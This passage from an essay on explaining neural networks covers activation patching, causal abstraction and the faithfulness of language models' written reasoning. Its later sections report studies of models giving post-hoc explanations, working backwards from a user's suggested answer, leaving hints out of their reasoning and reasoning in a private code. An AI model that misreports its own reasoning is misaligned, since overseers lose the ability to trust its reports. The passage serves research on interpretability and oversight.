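The difference between a model's function and the computer running it matters more when the computer goes wrong. Suppose a memory fault changes the first digit of Sara's income while the bank's computer is processing her application, and the computer refuses her a loan that the model's function would have given her. A perfect account of the function would not explain the refusal. The refusal was an event that a particular machine produced, so it seems right to ask for its causes. Buijsman's view fits well for questions about what a whole class of functions can or cannot do, because those questions are mathematical.

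### Removing and replacing activations

Suppose a bank uses a very small network to add up an applicant's debts. One hidden neuron adds the car loan to the card debt, another passes on the student loan, and the output is the sum of their activations. For two applicants, Nina and Omar, the figures in thousands are:

| | Car | Card | Student | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
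| Nina | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Omar | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. If an engineer ablates the first neuron while the network processes Nina's debts, the output falls from 8 to 1. The engineer learns that the output depends on this neuron, but not what the neuron contributes.

*Patching* means replacing an activation with one from a different input. If the engineer replaces Nina's 7 with Omar's 9, the output is 10, which is Omar's car and card debts plus Nina's student loan. This is good evidence that the neuron carries the sum of the first two debts.

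Both methods resemble the roundworm experiments behind Craver's test of mutual manipulability, and they can go wrong in similar ways. Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, much as extreme stimulation can kill a worm's neuron.

Networks can also have backup components. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the circuit they found for this task, some components copied the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these components, others took over the copying. Anyone who removed the original components and looked only at the output would have underestimated their importance.

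Researchers therefore test a circuit by removing parts in combination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two of the standards. A circuit *C* is complete if, for every set *K* of its parts, the difference

|F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

is small, where *M* is the whole model and F measures performance on the task. If a circuit leaves out the backups, then removing the components they replace will damage the circuit much more than the model, and the circuit will fail this test. A circuit is minimal if each of its parts makes a difference to performance, at least after the removal of some of the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a circuit cannot always be complete, minimal and an accurate imitation of the model all at once.

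To decide what an activation represents, they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- *Information.* The activation correlates with a property of the input.
- *Use.* Removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* Patching in an activation from another input can make the model treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

Patching shows what an activation represents only if the two inputs differ in the property of interest and in nothing else that matters. Suppose the postcode bank's model has a neuron that is active only for good postcodes. Its activation also correlates with income, because postcodes do. If an engineer patches the activation from Ruth, who has a high income and a good postcode, into the run of a low earner with a bad postcode, the refusal becomes an approval. The engineer might conclude that the neuron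 represents income, but the two applicants also differ in postcode. Patching between two people with equally good postcodes but different incomes changes nothing.

### Four conditions, and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be:

- *Model-level.* It explains the network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include web searches, other models or a procedure for choosing among possible words.
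- *Ontic.* It cites real entities. A pen did not fall off a desk because the aether pushed it, since there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It describes a chain of causes from start to finish without gaps. That a cube contains tungsten is a real fact about it, but does not show step by step why it is heavy.
- *Falsifiable.* It makes predictions that researchers can test.

The ontic condition resembles the demand by Darwin's critics for evidence that gemmules existed. In a network, the entities are usually *features*, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture, which researchers must infer from patterns of activation. The falsifiable condition requires testable predictions but not successful ones, so an explanation can be valid in this sense and still be wrong.

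Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce the "ur-explanation", an ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. A correct explanation would match this account. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model.

One explanation of the network that adds debts is that it adds the car loan to the card debt and then adds the student loan. Another is that it adds the card debt to the student loan and then adds the car loan. Both are behaviourally faithful, because they give the right total for every applicant. But for Nina the intermediate sum is 7 on the first explanation and 3 on the second, and the network's first neuron has an activation of 7. Only the first explanation is explanatorily faithful. Engineers who fit surrogate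 models to a network's outputs aim only at behavioural faithfulness.

Explanatory faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation good. A record of every multiplication in a large network would match the network at every step but be useless to a human reader. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, observed that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation must compress what it describes, and that how much detail to keep depends on its purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer it.

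### Explanations that the conditions leave out

Requiring a gapless chain of causes rules out several familiar kinds of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the examples of explaining ice-cream sales by their correlation with shark attacks, the heart by its purpose of pumping blood, and a metal rod's expansion by the law that metals expand when heated. To be valid in their sense, an explanation of the rod's expansion would have to describe how heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously and sit further apart.

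The ice-cream example should be excluded, since closing the ice-cream stalls would not prevent shark attacks. But heating the rod makes it longer, so the law supports an intervention and identifies a cause. The explanation is causal on Woodward's theory, even though it describes no mechanism. The condition therefore combines two demands, that an explanation cite causes and that it describe every step.

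The same combination excludes some good explanations of networks. Buijsman mentions face-recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. They were trained mainly on light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when developers made the data more representative. This intervention supports an ordinary etiological explanation of the gap, although the explanation leaves out what happens inside the network.

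Other explanations cite no causes. Buijsman gives an example based on a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about fairness. Suppose we want a medical test to treat women and men alike in three ways. It should give the same share of each group a positive result, detect the same share of carriers of a disease in each, and clear the same share of non-carriers. Let *p* be the share of a group who are carriers, *t* the share of carriers who test positive, and *f* the share of non-carriers who do. The share of the group who test positive is then

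*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

If 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are carriers, the two groups test positive at the same rate only if *t*, the rate among carriers, equals *f*, the rate among non-carriers. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, for example, 26 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men test positive. But if *t* = *f*, the test is useless, because carriers are no more likely to test positive than anyone else.

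This explains why no network can meet all three requirements, just as Euler's argument explained why nobody could complete the walk in Königsberg. A researcher who traced every activation in one network would learn how it fails, but not that all others must fail too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly answer this by saying that their definition only marks out a field, and that work outside it may be just as valuable. *Evaluating Explanations* also counts appeal to general laws as a virtue, and rejects the contrast between laws and mechanisms as a false dichotomy, since a law can help to explain and unify low-level details. But the same paper describes causal-mechanistic form as essential to any valid scientific explanation. That requirement is too strong for science as a whole, because it would rule out the fairness theorem and the explanation of the face-recognition systems, though it is harmless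 as a definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Explanations that cite functions are less affected by this problem. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the usual divide-and-conquer methods do not show how a trained system works as a whole. They think society needs this functional understanding for safety, and recommend searching for mechanisms to get it. Saying that a group of neurons serves to detect wheels is acceptable on any view if the speaker can also describe how the group detects them and what the rest of the network does with the result.

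### Two mechanisms for one task

*Evaluating Explanations* opens with a case in which two research teams seemed to have valid but inconsistent explanations. Researchers trained small networks to take two rearrangements of five cards in a row and identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as making one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and one of them always matches the combined effect.

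Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with every possible answer. With the simplest matrices, this comparison amounts to making both rearrangements, undoing a possible answer, and counting the cards that are back where they started. The correct answer brings back all five cards, while a wrong answer brings back at most three, because it is impossible for only one card to be out of place. The networks then output the answer with the highest count.

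Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into sets. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five cards form five sets of 24, according to where the first card ends up. If one rearrangement moves the first card to third place, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combined rearrangement must be one of the 24 that send the first card to fifth place. Doing the same for the other cards leaves only one possibility.

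Either mechanism could produce the right answers, so both explanations were causally adequate. They are also more similar than they look. We can count the cards that return to their places by following each card separately, so in this simple version the sets supply exactly what the matrix calculation needs.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and others, 2024) addresses the conflict by examining networks with one hidden layer. It identifies structure that both teams had missed and gives a fuller description that partly unifies the two accounts.

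Wu and colleagues tested the description by turning it into a *compact proof*, which guarantees a network's accuracy with less calculation than running it on every input. For five cards, there are 14,400 pairs of rearrangements to run. Someone who understands how the network works should not need to run them all, just as someone who knows Euler's rule need not try every route. The proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on this task, and were three times faster than checking every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

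This is better evidence than showing that a mechanism would give the right answers, because a false description of a network's structure is unlikely to yield a valid shortcut. More than half of the networks still lack such a strong guarantee, either because they work differently or because the description is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as the most promising way to evaluate explanations (Jaburi worked on both papers), but admit that nobody yet knows how to get informative ones for much larger models.

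### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general theory for comparing an algorithm of a few steps with a network of perhaps billions of neurons. The theory is meant to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Scientists have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains, where many small variables combine into a few large ones.

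A researcher divides the network's neurons into groups and assigns each group to a variable in the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a group of neurons always has the effect that changing the corresponding variable would have.

For the network that adds debts, we can compare these two algorithms:

- *Car first.* Add the car loan to the card debt, then add the student loan.
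- *Student first.* Add the card debt to the student loan, then add the car loan.

To test the car-first algorithm, the researcher assigns its intermediate sum to the first neuron. She runs the algorithm on Nina's debts but uses Omar's intermediate sum, which gives 9 + 1 = 10. She then runs the network on Nina's debts and patches Omar's activation into the first neuron. The network also outputs 10.

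If she assigns the student-first sum to the same neuron, the test fails. Omar's card debt and student loan come to 10, and adding Nina's car loan gives 15, so the patched network should output 15, but it still outputs 10. Patching the second neuron instead gives 11, so that test fails too.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. The car-first algorithm scores 100 per cent when its intermediate sum is matched to the first neuron. A large network has too many possible swaps to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. A single variable may also be spread over many neurons, in which case researchers use automated methods to search for the combination of activations that encodes it.

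The theory provides a precise test of whether an explanation is faithful. Both algorithms give the right totals, so only swaps can distinguish them. Like the worm experiments, this tests whether the steps of a process cause one another as described.

### Several algorithms that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation standing. They trained networks small enough to let them try every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and gave an output of 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. There is more than one way to calculate this:

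| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and outputs 1 if both conditions are true. Another computes "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 if either condition is true.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for explanations using two methods common among researchers. The first is to look for a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret the neurons in that part. With this method, they found many parts that reproduced the outputs without error, and several consistent interpretations of each. The second is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that match its variables under swaps. They tried only two algorithms, and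 both scored 100 per cent, each in several different places.

Méloux and colleagues borrow a term from statistics and conclude that such explanations are not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one can meet the field's standards. They count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same target and simplify it by the same method, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations with different purposes can differ without conflicting, as when a chemist and a baker explain the same loaf.

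A second version of the debt network shows how this can happen. Suppose its three hidden neurons copy the three debts, and its output adds them all at once. The researcher treats the car and card neurons together as the intermediate sum of the car-first algorithm. When she patches both from Omar into Nina's run, the output is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, which matches that algorithm. She then treats the card and student neurons together as the student-first sum. Patching both gives 5 + 6 + 4 = 15, which matches the other algorithm. Both algorithms will pass every such test, although the network never calculates either intermediate sum; the researcher does that addition when she treats two neurons as one variable.

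*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps that connect neurons to variables can be as complicated as we like. The definition of causal abstraction allows such maps, but most researchers use only *linear* ones, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, because they suspect that networks store features in this way.

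The network that copies debts shows why. Its hidden layer still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate anything that depends on the three debts, and the result will look like a variable that was already in the layer. Sutter and colleagues also report perfectly matching language models with random weights to an algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John, even though those models had learned nothing and could not do the task. A match that is just as good for an untrained network has the same defect as a saliency map that ignores the weights.

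They argue that linear maps may miss features that a network stores nonlinearly, but that nobody has a principled rule for how complex a nonlinear map may be. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Requiring linear maps does not always solve the problem. Adding two debts is a linear operation, so banning nonlinear maps would not rule out either explanation of the network that copies the debts.

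Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the model. This may be enough for an engineer repairing a fault, since several explanations could lead to the same repair. Another is to add stricter criteria, or to accept an explanation only if it passes several kinds of test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would give weight to simplicity, but they concede that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

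It is also reasonable to doubt how far the result extends to large models, because the example with two inputs has only four possible combinations of inputs, and so few swaps in which a wrong algorithm could fail. But more inputs do not always expose a wrong algorithm. The network that copies debts matches both algorithms whatever the applicants owe.

The results are harder to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for trusting good explanations. They think that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at each layer, and the activations pass tests of what they represent, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. They also hold that each model has only one ur-explanation. There may well be only one full truth about how a network calculates its output. The network that copies debts, for example, adds all three at once. But an algorithm that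 misdescribes this can still predict the result of every swap, so an explanation can succeed without being close to the truth. The argument also depends on the premise that no rival explanation would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues could check this only because their networks were tiny.

Findings about particular activations are much more secure than claims about the algorithm a network follows. If an engineer patches one activation and the model approves an applicant it had refused, the decision depended on that activation, whichever algorithm she believes the network follows. To claim that the model "first works out the applicant's neighbourhood", she would also have to show that this step takes place in the network and not in the map she used to interpret it.

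## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

An engineer who wants to know why a network gave an answer can change its inputs or activations and see how the output changes. If the network is a language model, she can also ask it for an explanation. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes each token from all the text before it, including what it has just written. It can therefore write an explanation before or after the answer.

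Many models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it can help cause the answer it explains. An explanation written after the answer cannot, just as the woman's remark to her friend could not have led her to take the job.

A text can cause an answer and still explain it wrongly. The analyst's note about bad loans started the run on the bank, but the loans were sound. We therefore need to know both whether the text helped to cause the answer and whether it describes what produced it. All four combinations seem to occur:

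| | Describes what produced the answer | Does not describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to cause the answer | Claude works out the square root of 0.64 on the way to an answer | A model writes its steps in a private code |
| Does not cause the answer | Models correctly report random preferences that researchers trained into them | Claude adds 36 and 59, then describes a method it did not use |

Researchers use the word "faithful" for an explanation that causes the answer, one that describes how the model reached it, or one that does both. *CASE* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. This definition doesn't require the reasoning to describe how the model reached the answer. A model could meet it by writing "the answer is B" and then answering B, and the paper warns that forcing the text alone to determine the answer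 may produce such chains.

*Position* (2026) gives a test of whether a language model's stated reasoning describes what produced its answer. Suppose a model scores April's job application and writes that her degree was decisive. A researcher can change the degree and see whether the score changes as the reasoning implies. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires both that the answer depend on the reasoning and that the reasoning identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, although it need not include every internal computation.

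The square root in the table comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features led to each part of the output, and found that Claude did compute the square root of 64 where its reasoning called for it. Claude still computed the root correctly when they varied the final answer that the user suggested. It is reasonable to infer from the order of the steps that the written root then helped to cause the answer. Replacing it with a different root would test this.

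Claude did worse when the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 and for dividing by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. The user's answer caused the reasoning. The written 0.8 may then have helped to produce the final 4, or the user's answer may have produced both, just as an empty tank causes both a zero reading on the fuel gauge and a stopped car.

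We often cannot detect such backward reasoning by reading the text. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave models the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next token. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the reasoning contained fewer of the answer's words but depended more on the answer.

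Coded reasoning is a clearer case of text that causes an answer without describing how the model reached it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on reasoning in which a fixed code replaced the numerals and key words. Such a model needs its text, but paraphrasing the text in ordinary English makes it useless to the model. Someone who knows the code could read the real steps, so whether the text describes them depends partly on who is reading.

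### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

The full study, which the company published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, found two paths working in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave about 92. The other computed only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

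Carrying the one would also have produced 95, and it gives the right sum for any two numbers. The explanation is therefore causally adequate, but tracing found no sign that Claude used this method. The explanation was partly right, because Claude did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but it was wrong about carrying the one and adding the tens separately.

Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short questions, so tracing could have missed a carrying step. But an intervention supports the traced path for the last digit. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

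Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. If so, its answer about carrying resembles the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings. Claude could have justified its sum by writing "you can check this by carrying the one", but it wrongly claimed that it had added the numbers that way.

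### Later reports that are correct

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models what the weights were. A model might learn, for example, to give ceiling height three times the weight of rent when choosing flats, which it could not infer from what people usually want in a flat. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models reported their weights accurately and that the experiment had strong controls against guessing from the input.

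Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves, without monitoring their choices as they made them. Training could have given a model both its preferences and a separate record of them. The record would be correct, but if an engineer changed only the preferences, the model might keep reporting the old ones.

Some researchers therefore count a model's report as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan's definition, as *Don't Ask* (2026) explains, requires a causal connection between the state and the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the report to be accurate and the state to influence it internally, so a model that notices something odd in its own earlier output does not count. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the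 state, not just turn the state directly into words.

Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic used *concept injection* to test whether a model's reports about its internal state depend on that state. They add the pattern of activations for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Claude models detected these changes some of the time. Because the experiment changes the internal state and tests the effect on the report, it provides better evidence of dependence than a report that merely sounds right.

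But "someone has changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test Anthropic's models in this way, so the result casts doubt on the Claude findings without refuting them.

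Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which used short descriptions of good and bad acts. The experimenters sorted the descriptions into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model some examples, and asked it to sort the rest. The model did well, but it could have done so without knowledge of its own activations, just by noticing that the bad acts were mostly in one group. When Singh and colleagues instead sorted the descriptions by an arbitrary pattern of activations that didn't match their meanings, accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

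Singh and colleagues require more than a causal link for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Even if the rule were reliable, they would not call it introspection, because nothing in it represents the activations as its own. That seems right about introspection, but an explanation can meet a lower standard. A fuel gauge does not represent itself as a gauge, yet a driver can rely on it if the needle moves with the petrol and with little else. The trials with misleading prompts matter for explanation because they suggest that models' reports respond to too many other things.

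Later evidence has not settled the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the changes caused the reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed. One study it cites found that models' judgements about language matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports often cannot establish introspection without evidence about the mechanism. In ordinary use, someone who asks a model how it reached an answer has even less evidence, because no one has tested whether changing the model's internal states would change its report.

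### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's chain of thought often omits causes of its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in questions for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models acknowledged relying on the hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

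Such experiments show that the text leaves out a cause of the answer, but the text may still have been a cause itself. A hint can lead a model to write one-sided reasoning, which then leads it to the hinted answer. If a language model marked April down for her race, its reasoning might discuss only her experience and still help to lower her score. She could justifiably complain about the omission whether or not the text affected her score.

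### Removing, rewording and replacing the reasoning

To find out whether the text affects the answer, researchers change the text. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023. Liu and colleagues use three, and compare the probability of the model's original answer before and after each change:

- *Necessity.* Tell the model to answer without reasoning.
- *Paraphrasability.* Reword the reasoning and keep its meaning.
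- *Substantivity.* Replace it with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task.

If *p* is the original probability of the answer and *q* is its probability without reasoning, the necessity score is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

The score is near 0 when the reasoning made little difference and near 1 when it made a great deal. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 still gives 0.83, even though the model would nearly always have given the same answer. A high score therefore does not mean that the answer would probably have been different. Liu and colleagues mainly use the scores to see how a model's reasoning changes during training, and this matters less for that purpose.

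The tests can give different results for the same text. The coded reasoning should pass the necessity test, because the model needs it, but fail a test that rewords it. A model that needs only the extra computation could write about anything. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that training can produce models that do well on some tasks after writing only dots.

### Answers that are present before the reasoning

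In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked inside language models for their answers before the models had begun to reason. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks that each had two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from given premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

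For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded a model's activations just before it began its reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They then measured how closely the activations for new questions pointed in that direction, and tried to predict the model's answers from this measurement.

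They report the success of these predictions as an AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and tried replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges across the five models were:

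| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. The larger Gemma model, for example, got 65 per cent of these questions right without reasoning and 90 per cent with it. On anachronisms, it got about 87 per cent right with or without reasoning.

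Removing the reasoning changed no more than 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer mostly did not depend on the reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker because there were only two possible answers. A model that guessed evenly between them without its reasoning would still give the same answer half the time. A change in 20 per cent of answers could therefore mean that the model needed its reasoning for about 40 per cent of them. The larger Gemma model changed 52 per cent of its answers on sport, which is about what we would expect if it had guessed every time. The results for social acceptability are much stronger evidence for the conclusion, because removing the reasoning changed at most one answer in 50.

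### Not needed, but able to change the answer

On anachronisms, removing the larger Gemma model's reasoning changed 2 per cent of its answers, while misleading reasoning changed 70 per cent. These results can seem to conflict, because the first suggests that the reasoning text has no effect on the answers and the second suggests that it has a large one.

These findings are compatible because one compares the original text with no text and the other compares it with altered text. A driver who knows her way home would take the same route if someone removed the road signs, but she might take a detour if a false sign marked her usual road as closed. Similarly, a model can have an answer before it reasons and give it up when the text supports a different one. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly". *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* draws the same distinction between whether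 a model needs its reasoning and whether the reasoning constrains what it writes next.

Misleading reasoning can change the answer, so the text counts as a cause of the answer on Woodward's theory. This does not settle whether the original reasoning was an actual cause on a particular occasion. The model was already inclined toward the answer that the original text supported. Removing the text leaves that inclination in place, just as filling the tank would have left the anti-theft device to stop the car. If the answer stays the same without the text, that is good evidence that the model could reach it without reasoning, but weaker evidence that the reasoning had no effect when it was present.

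Cox and colleagues also changed the model's inclination by *steering*, which meant adding the "yes" or "no" direction to its activations while it was reasoning and answering. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large random direction. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that he was a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In another case, a model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, repeated this, and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

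The first example suggests that an inclination towards an answer can shape the reasoning, and the second suggests that it can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have directly affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

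They also argue that coherent false reasoning shows that steering left the models' ability to reason intact. Another model classified a sample of 200 steered texts. It judged that 47 had false premises that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises and an answer that did not follow from them. Much of the steering therefore seems to have damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

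### Concepts shared with a direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested, with five models and four sets of questions, whether a faithful chain of thought can be recognised by checking if it uses the same internal concepts as a direct answer. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features active at the answer when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning.

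Many features were active in both runs. When Wang and colleagues removed these shared features from the direct run, the probability of the answer fell sharply, whereas removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. So the shared concepts help produce the answer.

The amount of sharing, however, is only weakly related to how much they contribute. Wang and colleagues divided the cases at the median on each measure, so that half had a high overlap and half had a large causal effect. Of the cases with a high overlap, 54 per cent had a large effect, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio of these percentages, called the *lift*, is 1.08, where 1 would mean no relation.

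The study included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. This prevents differences between the answers from distorting the comparison, but it excludes every case in which reasoning changed the answer, where the text most clearly mattered. The main test also removes features from a run that contains no written reasoning, so it cannot show that the text caused anything. Wang and colleagues found similar effects in the runs with reasoning, but they again changed the features, not the text.

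They also found that some shared concepts with a large effect never appeared in the written reasoning, so a reader who checked that reasoning against the answer would miss them.

### Tasks that models fail without written reasoning

Yes-or-no questions about sport and manners are a poor guide to harder tasks. Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of puzzle, including calendar arithmetic and finding the largest island on a grid, because the small model Qwen3-4B got less than 20 per cent right without reasoning and more than 90 per cent with it. So for at least 70 per cent of these questions, the model found the right answer only when it could write out its reasoning first.

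*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) offers a theoretical account of the difference. A model can do some tasks, such as sorting messages into categories, in a single pass through its network, so erasing its chain of thought does not hurt its performance. Other tasks need many steps in sequence, and writing lets the model use the result of one pass in the next. Even then, the chain can omit the work that connects two written steps.

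*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that researchers have found reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it. That makes sense, because a model that has to store an intermediate result in its text will tend to do better if it writes down the right one. But text that the model needs may still not describe its steps, as the coded reasoning shows. The same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a single chain may contain both steps that the model needed and commentary that it did not.

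Cox and colleagues' findings may also not apply to models trained specifically to reason. They repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, and predicted its answers much less well on every task except anachronisms. Steering hardly changed its answers on any task. The researchers suggest that such models mostly work out their answers within the chain of thought, although their steering method may not suit this model.

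The best evidence on the most capable models concerns how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in text. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for tasks that the model completed half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was just over three minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every year for six years.

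Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 would probably fail at a task that takes a person several hours, so the reasoning it writes is likely to be among the causes of any correct answer. The model could often do a one-minute task without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write may only be commentary. Gould and Ward's median forecasts, which carry considerable uncertainty, are that frontier models could do tasks that take a person more than 7 minutes without a chain of thought by 2028, and more than 25 minutes by 2030. For a growing share of questions, a model's written reasoning would then reveal less about how it reached its answer, even if the reasoning looked the same as it does now.
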